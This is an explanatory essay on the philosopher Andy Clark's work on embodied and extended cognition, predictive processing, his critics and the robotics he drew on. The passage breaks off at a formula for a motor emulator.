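# Andy Clark's influence on 4E cognition, embodied robotics and debates about AI minds

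## What did Andy Clark argue about minds, bodies and tools?

Andy Clark (born 1957) is a British philosopher of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. He is best known for arguing that a mind can include things outside the body, such as a notebook. He directed the philosophy, neuroscience and psychology programme at Washington University in St Louis and the cognitive science programme at Indiana University, and held the chair in logic and metaphysics at Edinburgh. He is now Professor of Cognitive Philosophy at Sussex, where he leads a European project on predictive brains and cultural artefacts that runs until October 2027, according to the University of Sussex's *Prof Andy Clark* page. His first book was *Microcognition* (1989), on neural-network models of thought. Later books include *Being There* (1997), *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, which was written for a wider audience,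 *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) and *The Experience Machine* (2023).

For most of that time Clark has argued against a view of thinking that he named isolationism. In *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, Clark (1998) described an isolationist as someone who treats the world as a source of inputs and a place for outputs, and who thinks nearly all the problem-solving happens in between, in operations on a detailed inner model. Clark published his alternatives piecemeal from 1989 into the 2010s. Multiplying 347 by 26 can show how they differ, and Clark was writing about long multiplication with pen and paper as early as 1989.

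### The four Es

4E cognition is a family of theories that treat cognition as embodied, embedded, enactive or extended, rather than as something the brain does alone. Embodied theories hold that the body's build and movements contribute to cognition. An animal that bobs its head, for instance, can estimate depth with little computation, because near objects shift more in its view than far ones. Enactive theorists hold that cognition arises from a living being's active engagement with its world, and many of them want to explain it without internal representations, which are inner states that guide behaviour by standing for something else. Clark kept representations, but he read the robotics and vision research of the 1990s as evidence that they are sparser and closely tied to action. The philosopher Mog Stapleton, a former doctoral student of his, classes his work as "orthodox embodied cognitive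 science", because it follows in principle from assumptions that mainstream cognitive science already made.

Embedded and extended cognition are easily confused. On the embedded view, thinking relies heavily on the environment but happens inside the organism. On the extended view, features of the environment can be literal parts of the thinking system, or "partially constitute" it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* puts it. Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at Stirling, illustrates the difference with a mobile phone. Everyone agrees that the phone saves its owner's brain from having to store numbers. On the extended view, the phone is sometimes also part of the owner's memory, with the same standing as some of the owner's neurons. Someone who holds the embedded view can predict exactly the same behaviour, so timing how fast people find a number will not by itself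 show which view is right.

### The 007 principle

In *Microcognition*, Clark reasoned from evolution that the creature most likely to succeed is the one best equipped to deal with its surroundings, and that storing and processing information takes resources. He drew from this the 007 principle, whose name recalls the spy who knows only what the mission requires. Bowdoin College course notes on the book summarize the principle as saying that organisms store and process only enough information to get the job done.

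In *Where Brain, Body and World Collide*, Clark (1998) used human vision as an example. Experimenters altered parts of a picture while a viewer's eyes were jumping from one spot to another. They swapped a tree for a shrub or removed a hat, and viewers mostly noticed nothing unless they knew what to watch for. Clark concluded that the visual system fetches details as needed instead of building a full model of the scene, much as a shop with fast suppliers can seem to have everything in stock. The inference is plausible but not certain, since a viewer might store the tree and fail to compare it with the shrub.

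Someone who multiplies 347 by 26 in their head has to work out 347 × 6 = 2,082, remember that while working out 347 × 20 = 6,940, and then add the two to get 9,022. On paper, the same person does six single-digit multiplications and an addition, and never has to remember much more than one small product and a carry. The brain still has to supply the times table and the procedure, but it doesn't have to store 2,082 because that is written down.

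The evolutionary support for Clark's view is open to dispute. Lawrence Shapiro argued in *James Bond and the Barking Dog* that natural selection, properly understood, gives no reason to expect creatures to exploit their environments in this way. If he is right, there is one less reason to hold the view, but it could still be true.

### Scaffolding

Leaving a number like 2,082 out of memory makes sense only if it is stored somewhere else. In *Being There*, Clark used the word "scaffolding" for outside structure, such as tools, language or institutions, that makes a task easier for the brain. Hooker (1998), in a review also titled *Being There*, picks out termites as the model case. No termite has a plan of the mound. Each drops balls of earth near other balls, and the growing piles change what the termites do next, until walls and arches form. Clark thought that people do something similar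 with language and culture, which help naturally short-sighted and fragmented brains produce coherent behaviour.

Someone multiplying on paper uses the page to hold the partial products and keep track of place value. The 4 in 347 means forty because of its column, and the zero at the end of 6,940 shows that the second line counts tens. The work then goes in a loop from brain to hand to page to eye. Clark described academic writing in the same terms, with a brain that reacts to old notes, leaves new marks in the margins, and then reacts to those. He also reported that some people with Alzheimer's disease lived more independently than their poor results on standard tests suggested they could. At home they had labels on rooms and objects, a diary, and a book of annotated photographs of friends and relatives, and they left things like the chequebook in plain view.

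None of this settles whether cognition is embedded or extended. Hooker, who otherwise admired Clark's work, complained that it gave no principle for saying where the organism stops once it and its surroundings have remade each other. Clark did suggest that, to count as part of cognition, an outside item must at a minimum do work that cognitive science normally assigns to the brain, such as storing, searching or transforming information. The partial products written down during long multiplication seem to meet this condition, but the lamp that a light-following robot steers towards does not.

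### The extended mind

Clark developed a fuller answer with the philosopher David Chalmers in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), whose first footnote lists them "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis". They began with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button, which takes about 300 including the time to select it. These estimates came from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who also found that players press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the game does. They argued that using the implant seems as cognitive as using imagination, and that the button has the same computational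 structure as the implant. The button differs only in being outside the skull, and they argued that this can't disqualify it, because whether the mind ends at the skull is the very question at issue.

From this they drew what others call the parity principle: a process that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head also counts as cognitive when it happens outside the head. If someone multiplies 347 by 26 by picturing the columns, we would readily call the intermediate result, 2,082, part of the calculation. By the parity principle, a 2,082 written on paper is also part of the calculation while it is under way.

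Clark and Chalmers added the case of Otto and Inga because a critic could accept all that and still hold that beliefs exist only inside the skull.

1. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this before she called it to mind, as people believe many things they are not currently thinking about.
2. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears of the exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.
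3. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. It is there when needed, and together with a person's wishes it guides what the person does.
4. The notebook entry plays that role for Otto, as biological memory does for Inga.
5. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the belief consisted partly of marks on paper.

Many people object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody says this, because she uses her memory without holding beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same unreflective way. Clark and Chalmers supported their argument with the case of a twin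 who matches Otto exactly from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the difference between their notebooks explains why.

They did not want a mind that takes in every library, so they set out the features that make Otto's case convincing. These became known as the trust-and-glue conditions. In Clark's restatement there are three:

- The resource is reliably available and its owner typically consults it. Otto will not say "I don't know" until he has looked.
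- The owner can get at the information easily when it is needed.
- The owner automatically endorses what comes back, trusting it about as much as a clear memory.

The 1998 paper also mentioned that Otto had consciously endorsed each notebook entry in the past and had written it down for that reason. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require this, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. Clark judged that Otto's notebook met the three conditions but a book in his own home library did not. He thought mobile access to Google failed because users should not accept its results automatically, and that other people usually failed too but might pass in rare cases.

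The multiplier's scrap of paper would also fail the trust-and-glue conditions, because it was used for about a minute and then thrown away. If the multiplier instead copied 347 × 26 = 9,022 into a notebook, always carried it, and used its entries without checking them, then by this argument the person would believe the answer even while the notebook was shut. Under the parity principle, the page counts as part of the thinking process, but a record must meet the trust-and-glue conditions to count as one of the person's standing beliefs.

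The argument relies on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a memory because of what it does in the whole system, whatever it is made of. Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton (2019), in *Andy Clark and His Critics*, add that this role has to be defined coarsely. Otto's notebook matches Inga's memory only if memory is described in general terms, as information stored and ready to guide action. A finer description would include features the notebook lacks, such as people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. A functionalist who takes such features to be part of what memory is can consistently deny that Otto's notebook entry counts as a belief. Clark and Chalmers did not think the external item had to copy the brain in detail, and Wheeler warns against reading the parity principle that way.

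Clark and Chalmers defended the coarse description on explanatory grounds. They thought a notion of belief that covers both Otto and Inga was deeper and more unified, and they were willing to revise ordinary usage to get it. The Otto story alone cannot establish this, and most later objections challenge this claim in some way. They left conscious experience out of their argument about the extended mind, allowing that it might depend only on what happens inside the head.

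### Cognitive niche construction

Otto's story concerns an adult using a tool he already has, but in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, Clark (2005) asked what happens to people who grow up among such tools. He borrowed the idea of niche construction from biology, where it means that animals alter the environments that then shape them. For example, beavers inherit dams, and the dams change which beavers do well. Clark saw the same loop in how an individual learns over a lifetime. He defined cognitive niche construction as the process by which animals build physical structures that transform problems in ways that help, or sometimes hinder, thinking about them.

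In Clark's bartending example, a novice inherits differently shaped glasses and a custom about which drink goes in which. Experts line up the glasses in the order of the drinks, so they can see which drink comes next instead of having to remember it.

Clark's major example is language. In *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (2006), he drew on research by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. On their account, people are born able to pick out one, two or three things and to tell roughly eight dots from sixteen, but they also need number words to think about exact larger numbers. Hardly anyone can picture ninety-eight things, but anyone who can count knows that "98" names one quantity between 97 and 99. The findings came from brain imaging, patients with different kinds of brain damage, and bilinguals, whose exact arithmetic draws on one particular language while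 their estimates do not. They are decent evidence that exact arithmetic depends on language. Clark further claimed that the words are part of the thought and do not merely trigger it. This is an interpretation, and he contrasted it with a rival view that people translate words into a more basic inner code.

Writing on paper saves the brain some storage during a calculation, but a numeral system can also change which skills an ordinary child can learn. In Roman numerals, 347 times 26 is CCCXLVII times XXVI, and the symbols do not fall into columns that are each worth ten times the next. *Why scaffolding is the wrong metaphor* points out that with Hindu-Arabic numerals, the standard methods work even for someone who doesn't know why they work, because the notation and its rules keep track of all the single-digit steps. A child who learns ten digits, a times table and one routine can multiply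 numbers of any length. Clark cited a computer simulation that made a similar point, in which virtual mariners passed tide tables down the generations and later ones learned to solve problems that had defeated their ancestors, with no genetic change.

### Predictive processing

By this stage, Clark saw thinking as relying on a mix of strategies, some involving the brain, some the body and some external tools. Colombo and colleagues remark that the natural conclusion would be that no single theory covers them all. Clark resisted that conclusion, and from 2013 he argued that predictive processing might supply the common mechanism.

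Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors in those predictions. Proponents describe the brain as a stack of levels. Each level sends down a guess about what the level below is registering, and the level below sends back the mismatch, or prediction error. The brain can reduce the error by revising the guess, which is how the theory explains perception, or by moving the body so that the input comes to fit the guess. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the second option into a mathematical framework called active inference, in which agents perceive and act to reduce expected prediction error.

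The theory probably appeals to Clark partly because it treats perception and action as two ways of doing one job, which suits an embodied account of the mind. A brain that deals mainly with what it failed to predict also has less to process, in the spirit of the 007 principle. Looking something up is another way to reduce uncertainty. When someone doing multiplication on paper is unsure of a carry and glances at the page, the theory gives the glance the same kind of explanation as the mental arithmetic around it. People who organize their surroundings, with columns and labels, also give their brains regularities to learn.

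The theory does not by itself show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. A prediction machine could do all its predicting inside the skull and treat notebooks as one more source of input, so Clark still needs the argument from parity. A brain that carries a layered model of the world is also somewhat at odds with the frugal creature of 1989, which knew only what the job required. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy put the choice in the title of a chapter on Clark's work: "Quick'n'Lean or Slow and Rich?"

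## How did his ideas spread through 4E cognitive science?

Hohwy's chapter appeared in *Andy Clark and His Critics*, a 2019 volume edited by three of Clark's former doctoral students. The book has eighteen chapters by other people, followed by Clark's 37-page *Replies to critics*. Colombo and colleagues report that Clark hoped to reach "a single, not wildly inconsistent, narrative". Several contributors, including Chalmers and Friston, have written papers with him. Others have argued for years that minds do not extend beyond the body, and much of the literature on the extended mind consists of exchanges with them.

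### Students, co-authors and allies

Most of the documented supervision dates from Clark's years at Edinburgh, 2004 to 2018. The three editors all took doctorates there, and the University of Edinburgh's *What our PhD students did next* lists their theses, which covered very different subjects. Elizabeth Irvine (2011) asked what the science of consciousness is a science of. Matteo Colombo (2012), whom Clark supervised jointly with the neuroscientist Peggy Seriès, studied how brains compute when people comply with social norms. Mog Stapleton (2012) wrote on the body's role in emotion and thought, the topic closest to Clark's own work. Dave Ward, an earlier student, wrote an enactive account of visual experience. He later returned to Edinburgh as a lecturer and supervised doctoral students with Clark.

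Several later students took up predictive processing. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Dr. Mark Miller* profile, Miller's doctoral research dealt with emotion, and he argued that the predictive brain has to be studied together with its body and surroundings. Deane (2021), in *The Shape of Subjectivity*, proposed that the sense of being a self comes from the brain's model of its own control over the body, and used this to explain why people can lose that sense under psychedelic drugs, in meditation and in depersonalization disorder. Nave (2022), whose three advisers included Clark, argued against the framework in *Every body's gotta eat*. She criticized the free energy principle, Friston's more general theory behind active inference, which treats staying alive as a kind of stability under disturbance. She objected that a pendulum has that kind of stability too, so the principle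 cannot explain why only living things work to keep themselves going.

Deane and Nave were the two doctoral students on XSPECT, a project Clark led from January 2017 and described in *Expecting Ourselves* (2017). The European Research Council gave the project €1.4 million over 48 months, according to Aarhus University's *Andreas Roepstorff involved in ERC Advanced Grant*. Its other members included the psychologist David Carmel and the philosopher Sam Wilkinson, and Miller joined later. The team wanted to explain conscious experience, which the 1998 paper on the extended mind had set aside, through the predictions an embodied creature makes about its own body and behaviour.

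Clark's co-authors Chalmers, Friston, Axel Constant and Michael Kirchhoff shaped the ideas they published with him, so their joint papers are evidence of collaboration more than one-way influence. Michael Wheeler has also written with Clark but is better described as an ally. He was never Clark's student; he wrote his doctorate at Sussex under Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, and finished it in 1996, two years before "The extended mind" came out. He has defended extended cognition ever since.

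### The coupling-constitution objection

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued against Clark since 2001. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which someone asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and Clark answers, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Their coupling-constitution objection is that being causally connected to a cognitive process does not make a thing part of that process. Nerve cells, for example, connect to the muscles they drive without being part of those muscles.

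Adams and Aizawa think Clark makes this mistake because he has no "mark of the cognitive", meaning a test for which processes are cognitive. Piredda (2017) describes the test they propose in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. To count as cognitive, a process must involve representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone interpreting them, and it must run on the kinds of mechanism that psychologists find in human memory, attention and so on. The ink in Otto's notebook fails the first requirement because it means something only because people read it as words. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa call their position "contingent intracranialism". They allow that a mind could in principle extend beyond the skull, but they deny that human minds do.

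Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a matching joke about a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex. Nobody supposes that the neuron recognizes a pattern by itself or that the notebook remembers by itself. The question is whether each is part of a larger system that does. He also saw no reason why every part of a cognitive process should have its own meaning, as long as some parts do, and Otto's brain supplies those. Adams and Aizawa had written that it was unclear how much of a cognitive process must meet their requirement. As Piredda points out, this concession allows for a process partly in the brain and partly on paper.

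William Ramsey, reviewing a 2010 collection that included both sides, thought the joke about parts missed the point, because Adams and Aizawa were arguing that joining a thing to a brain is not enough. They are right that coupling alone proves nothing. But Clark's case for Otto also relied on the role the notebook plays, and their objection defeats that part of the case only if the role is the wrong kind. Piredda goes further and accepts the inference from coupling to constitution, arguing that scientists should use coupling to decide what belongs to a cognitive system. This position is consistent, but it rests on a claim about coupling that the critics deny.

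### Embedded and scaffolded alternatives

One can accept nearly all of Clark's examples without accepting the extended mind. An early commentary on *Being There* took this position in its title, *The Mind: Embodied, Embedded, but not Extended*. Clark (2010) made the same distinction in *Finding the Mind*, where he wrote that *Supersizing the Mind* had a "double mission", first to display the research on embodied and embedded cognition and then to build on it.

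The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts only the first part. He offers embedded cognition as the more conservative account of the same facts and makes three main objections to extended cognition. First, human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as the generation effect, in which people remember what they produced themselves better than what they read. Second, psychologists need a subject that persists. To study how a child learns to speak, they have to follow one child for years, and a system made of a child plus a toy or picture book the child uses briefly does not last long enough. Third, scientists who adopted Clark's view would still have to distinguish the biological parts of a mind from the rest, so they might only be renaming the old division between minds and tools.

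In *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark answered the complaint about memory by arguing that what counts is "the way the information is poised to guide reasoning" and behaviour. He added that we would not deny that an alien had beliefs just because its memory had different quirks from ours. Wheeler extended this with a thought experiment in which a brain injury removes the generation effect from someone's memory and leaves the rest intact. He argued that we would still call it memory, so a notebook should not be ruled out as memory for lacking the effect.

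The test works less well for larger differences. A review of *Supersizing the Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists several. Otto has to perceive his entries, while Inga's beliefs can affect what she does without coming to mind, and they adjust automatically when she learns something new. If they learned that the museum had moved, Inga would at once stop expecting to find it near the shops on 53rd Street, but every related entry in Otto's notebook would stay as it was until he rewrote it. Any one of these differences might not matter, but together they make it harder to say that the notebook and the memory play the same role, even when one describes that role coarsely.

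Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020) respond to the objection about persistence in *Extended active inference* by observing that the brain also forms temporary coalitions among its own regions, depending on the task. If being temporary does not disqualify those coalitions, it should not disqualify one that includes a phone. This is a fair reply about processes, but a weaker one about standing beliefs such as Otto's. David Kirsh, whose Tetris research Clark and Chalmers had used, argues in *Andy Clark and His Critics* that real cognitive extension is always brief. The complaint about renaming is the hardest to answer because the two views predict the same behaviour, so Clark has to show that his way of drawing the mind's boundaries leads researchers to better explanations.

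Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, doubts that the Otto example is a good guide to how people use tools. Most of the resources that support human thought, such as maps, libraries and apprenticeships, are shared. Other people have access to them, so users have reason to guard against error and deception. Sterelny therefore prefers to speak of scaffolded minds. He treats the extended mind as at most a special case in a longer history of groups building material supports for thought and passing them on.

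Clark's trust-and-glue conditions deal with part of this worry, since a resource that its owner must keep checking does not qualify. He has also come to use both descriptions together. Constant and colleagues write of "individually extended minds" nested inside larger niches that many people built. Sterelny could accept that picture and still ask what the word "extended" adds. Ramsey makes the point with a kitchen blender. If humans had evolved a blending organ, we would count it as part of digestion, but nobody concludes from this that the blender is part of the digestive system.

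### The second wave

Richard Menary and John Sutton tried to defend the extended mind without relying on any likeness between outside items and the brain. Their approach, known as the second wave, replaces parity with what Sutton calls the complementarity principle. Under this principle, an outside item can belong to a mind because it does something the brain does badly or cannot do, as long as the two work together closely. In Menary's example of long division, pencil and paper belong to the process because the person gets the answer by writing and moving the figures, even though nothing in the brain resembles a sheet of paper.

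Sutton's best-known case comes from Evelyn Tribble's research on Elizabethan theatre. Companies put on several different plays a week with hardly any rehearsal. Actors managed this because the stage doors, written plots and apprenticeship system provided much of the information they would otherwise have had to memorize. Sutton only has to show how the stage doors and the actors' memories complement each other, whereas a parity theorist would have to find something in the head that resembles a stage door.

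This answers Rupert's complaint about memory, since differences between notebooks and brains now count in favour of extension. But as Ramsey saw, parity was also the best reply to Adams and Aizawa. It gave a reason to count the notebook as part of the mind, which is that the notebook does the same job as something already inside the head. Close cooperation is a weaker reason, because a person chopping wood and an axe also act on each other continuously, and the axe is not part of the person.

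Clark treats parity and complementarity as compatible. He described parity as a way to get rid of "biochauvinistic prejudices" by ignoring where a process happens when judging whether it is cognitive. On that reading, parity never required external items to resemble internal ones, and complementarity explains why people use tools. This fits what he wrote about language and numerals, which help because they are unlike anything the brain supplies. The reading still doesn't settle what makes something part of a mind. Adams raised that problem again in the 2019 volume, and Wheeler, though an ally of Clark, pursued a similar line in a chapter that goes beyond both principles.

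### Enactivists, Hohwy and the place of prediction

Clark's disagreements with enactivists vary with the kind of enactivism they hold. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. Sensorimotor enactivists treat action as essential to perception. Autopoietic enactivists ground cognition in the way living things maintain themselves. A third group focuses on how people make sense of things together, and radical enactivists deny that mental representation explains cognition.

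Clark objected to the sensorimotor enactivist Alva Noë's view that any difference in how two creatures' senses respond to movement must make their experience different. He called this view "sensorimotor chauvinism". Two creatures with different eyes might compensate in different ways and still see much the same thing.

Radical enactivists dispute Clark's use of representations. He keeps them, but as patterns of probability spread across a network, tuned to action and hard to translate into sentences. In an exchange over *Embodied Prediction*, he titled his reply to the philosopher Michael Madary "Predicting Peace: The End of the Representation Wars", but the dispute has continued. In the 2019 volume, Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero interpreted predictive processing in a way that plays down prediction, models and representation, and emphasizes information already available in the environment.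 Friston suggested that a creature need not always have a model of its world, because simply by existing it is one. Since people who disagree about representation can all accept predictive processing, the theory is unlikely to settle their dispute.

Hohwy objects from the opposite direction. On the predictive account, the brain has no direct access to the causes of its sensations. A patch of red could come from a traffic light, a car or a jacket, and the brain has to infer which from the signal and what it already expects. Hohwy concludes that the mind ends where the sensory signals come in, and that the brain can only make inferences about what lies beyond, including Otto's notebook. He also thinks this inference requires a richer inner model than Clark attributes to embodied creatures.

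Clark thinks the brain can be both lean and rich, because it can use a detailed model to work out when a simple routine will do. He answers the question about the boundary by appealing to action. In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, Clark (2022) argues that the brain chooses actions by predicting what would follow from each one and how much error would result, and that this may explain how it comes to exploit processes running through body and world. Constant and colleagues give the example of someone who sets a phone alarm for two hours before a flight. The person no longer feels the urge to keep checking the time, because the phone now handles part of the uncertainty.

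This is a good explanation of why predictive brains use tools so heavily. Hohwy can accept it, though, since the alarm still has to reach the brain through the ears. Clark and Hohwy can both use predictive processing to explain how people come to rely on a phone, but they disagree, as Clark and Rupert do, over whether that reliance makes the phone part of a mind.

### Extended active inference

The 2020 paper by Constant, Clark, Kirchhoff and Friston is the most ambitious attempt to put Clark's view into mathematics. It starts from the quantity that active inference says organisms keep low, free energy:

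F(s, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

Here s is what the senses register, η is the hidden state of the world, and μ is the state of the brain, which encodes a guess q about the world. D measures how far that guess is from the best one the evidence allows. The last term, surprisal, is larger for less probable sensations. It is about 0.7 for a sensation with a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 1/100. Perception lowers D by improving the guess, and action lowers surprisal by bringing about the sensations the organism expects.

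Constant and colleagues then write the equation again with the organism and its surroundings exchanged:

F(a, η) = D[q_η(μ) ‖ p(μ | a)] − ln p(a)

The organism's action, a, now takes the place of the sensation, and the physical state of the surroundings takes the place of the brain. That state encodes a "guess" about what the organism expects and prefers.

The paper's main example is a path that walkers wear across a park on the way to a café. At first there are several faint tracks, and a newcomer cannot tell which one leads there. The track that works attracts more walkers, who deepen it, and the deeper track attracts still more. If nine walkers in ten end up using it, the surprisal of that choice falls to about 0.1. The grass now holds information about where people want to go, and no walker has to remember it. The paper thus recasts cognitive niche construction as learning stored in the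 environment.

The paper also distinguishes offloading from what it calls uploading. Someone who sticks a note on the door as a reminder to buy milk has offloaded one task. Uploading happens when a whole population moves a task into the shared environment, such as storing phone numbers in phones, and the next generation inherits the arrangement. Recipes can work this way too, since many spices kill microbes in meat and cooks who follow a spicing tradition benefit without knowing why. In an example from evolution, earthworms still have kidneys suited to fresh water, plausibly because their burrows keep the soil moist enough that they never needed another kind.

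It is doubtful that any of this answers the coupling-constitution objection. Constant and colleagues say that the symmetry between brain and surroundings is a modelling "analogue" and "merely an assumption" that lets them write the model. Later they say that the model vindicates the parity principle, because learning outside the organism is formally equivalent to learning inside it. But they created that equivalence when they exchanged the symbols. A swinging weight and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation without being the same kind of thing, and Adams and Aizawa could accept all the mathematics and still insist that the path only helps walkers to think. The paper also restricts parity to the parts of the environment that niche construction has coupled to the organism, which makes coupling the test again.

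The paper does give a general statement of what makes a function cognitive, which Clark had long been reluctant to offer. On this account, cognitive functions track regularities in the world and so reduce uncertainty. That may be too broad, since it seems to include lawns and burrows, and Nave's complaint about pendulums would apply too. The paper's more useful contribution is an account of how dependence on a tool builds up over a lifetime or over generations. The authors suggest testing this account by simulating such systems and comparing the results with real behaviour, but they report no simulations of their own.

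### Evidence of reach beyond philosophy

British universities submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia to a national assessment that influences their funding, and the University of Edinburgh has twice submitted one on Clark. The 2014 study, *The Extended Mind, in Science and Society*, mentions free iPhone apps for sensory augmentation, which grew out of a £208,000 research grant, and Clark's post as scientific adviser to a games studio. It reports 135 references to his work in one article on technical communication. *Supersizing the Mind*, published in 2008, had by then passed 1,000 citations on Google Scholar.

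The later study, the University of Edinburgh's *Distributed cognition*, covers 2013 to 2020. In 2018 Clark consulted for six months with a Google team of about 50 people working on the future of AI assistants. The team's principal designer said that Clark's research "changed our future research agenda within Google". The start-up CyborgNest sold several hundred units of a chest-worn device that vibrates when its wearer faces north, and its chief executive cited Clark's work as one reason the device has no screen. Of the visitors to an Edinburgh exhibition on the extended mind, 47% said it had changed how they thought about the mind.

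Clark's present project, XSCAPE, has €10 million over six years and a team of 42 researchers and technicians, according to the Spanish heritage institute that coordinates it (Incipit, *Material Minds*). Clark is one of four principal investigators, with two archaeologists and a neuroscientist. They plan 41 case studies around the world, using eye-tracking among other methods, to find out whether the things people build change how they see and think (CORDIS, *Material Minds*). Researchers who revised Clark's ideas take part in the discussion around the project, with Sutton listed as a speaker and Menary and Constant as panellists in the programme of a 2024 workshop (XSCAPE, 2024).

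These figures show that people outside philosophy have read Clark, paid for his research and asked for his advice, but they are weaker evidence of what his ideas changed. Edinburgh chose its own witnesses, and a non-disclosure agreement keeps the details of the Google work private, so outsiders cannot trace any product to it. A large grant shows that reviewers found a plan promising. Citation counts include critics and papers that rely very little on his work. For example, *Situated Psychology* (Birk, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new approach to psychology that combines four perspectives. It discusses 4E cognition at length under one of them, alongside William James, the anthropologist Jean Lave's theory of learning and a historical approach, but mentions Clark only in passing.

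Miłkowski and colleagues suggest another reason why such influence is hard to measure. They argue that embodied, embedded, extended and enactive cognition make few predictions by themselves and work better as prompts for research. For example, a psychologist studying how a committee reaches decisions might follow these prompts and look at the documents on the table as well as the people. The psychologist could have got the idea from Clark or from Edwin Hutchins, who developed the theory of distributed cognition, and might cite neither.

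## Does a mind need a body that acts? Clark on robots and language models

Clark was drawing on robotics well before roboticists began to draw on his work. In the 1980s a typical mobile robot used its sensors to build a map, planned a route on the map, and only then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots without a map or a planner. He used layers of simple behaviours, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, and connected each layer directly to sensors and motors. Clark quotes Brooks's slogan, "The world is its own best model", in *Embodiment*, the long version of a 1999 article.

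Randall Beer, a computer scientist, evolved small neural networks until they could steer a simulated agent towards falling circles and away from falling diamonds. The successful agents swept back and forth beneath an object before approaching or avoiding it, so they told the shapes apart partly by moving.

Clark also used animals as examples, including the bluefin tuna, which seems about seven times too weak to swim as it does. Fluid dynamicists at MIT proposed that it rides natural currents and flaps its tail to make vortices that help it accelerate and turn.

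Clark's most fully worked example is the mole cricket, which he discusses in *Beyond the Flesh* (Clark, 2005) using an analysis by the biologist J. Scott Turner. A cricket sings by striking a patch of membrane on its wing. The patch is tiny compared with the wavelength of the song, so most of the effort goes into moving air around, and many species turn only 1.5 to 2% of their effort into sound. A horn reduces this loss because the air inside it pushes back on whatever drives it and resonates at a pitch set by the horn's length. Some mole crickets dig a horn by shaping one tunnel as a bulb and another as a flaring horn, and they sing from the narrow part between the two. One species turns 34% of its muscle power into sound this way, and its song carries 600 metres.

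The cricket digs a burrow, gives a test chirp, then keeps changing the shape and chirping until the burrow resonates at the right frequency. So only a routine for digging and listening had to evolve, which was probably much easier than evolving a horn on the body. Turner counts the burrow as part of the animal's physiology.

This shows that an animal's surroundings can do physical work for it. Showing that they can also do cognitive work requires a further argument, and Clark offered the cricket only as a "springboard" for thinking about pens, diagrams and words.

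### Representation-hungry problems

Some researchers went further and concluded from cases like these that cognition needs no internal representations. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio replied that these researchers' favourite examples all involve something the creature can currently sense, and that other problems are "representation-hungry". Someone planning next year's holiday has to think about something that doesn't exist yet, and someone picking out the valuable things in a house has to group objects that share no shape, colour or smell. Both tasks seem to require an inner state that stands in for what the senses don't supply.

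In the 1999 article, Clark contrasted this with a sunflower, which follows the sun only while there is sunlight. He thought the plant had no cognition, and that the ability to reason about absent things was a plausible mark of cognition.

Clark used work in robotics to test how far an embodied approach could go. Maja Matarić had built Toto, a robot that could return on command to places it had visited. Lynn Andrea Stein, also at MIT, extended it into Metatoto, which could find places it had never been. Her program took a floor plan and fed the robot the sonar readings it would have received along a route. Metatoto explored the building in simulation with the same machinery it used for real movement, and once Stein reconnected the real sensors, it could go straight to the target.

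Clark admired this but doubted that it would extend to every kind of thought. His example was the question of whether American gun makers should be liable for knowingly making more guns than the legal market could absorb. No sequence of sonar readings, or anything much like them, seems to capture liability or acceptable risk. One could stretch the idea of simulated movement to cover such concepts, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the inner models that Brooks had rejected.

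By 2005 Clark found the 1994 argument "less compelling than I once believed". He had come to think that it conflated reasoning about something absent with reasoning without any support from the senses. A carpenter who lays a small stick on a drawing to try out a strut is thinking about a door that doesn't exist, but can see the stick and the drawing. Such stand-ins can work better when they are sparse. The psychologist Judy DeLoache showed children aged two to three where a toy was hidden in a miniature room, then asked them to find the real toy in the real room. They did better with a flat picture than with a realistic model, and better with the model when it was behind glass.

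This weakens the case against the embodied approach, but it doesn't remove the need for representation, because somebody still has to treat the stick as a strut. Clark left explaining what symbols, inside or outside the head, contribute to this kind of thinking as the main challenge for the future.

### From prediction to representation

In *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush tried to define what an inner state needs, at minimum, to count as a genuine representation. They proposed that it must stand in for something, belong to a system of such stand-ins, and be able to do its job when the thing is unavailable. Their example was reaching for an object.

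Clark's lecture slides, *Computational Thinkers*, give the timing. Signals from the arm about its own position take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect a movement, yet people seem to correct a reach within the first 70. Clark and Grush inferred that the brain corrects the reach using a prediction of the signal. A copy of each motor command goes to a circuit they called an emulator, which works as follows:

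predicted feedback = f(starting state of the arm, current command)

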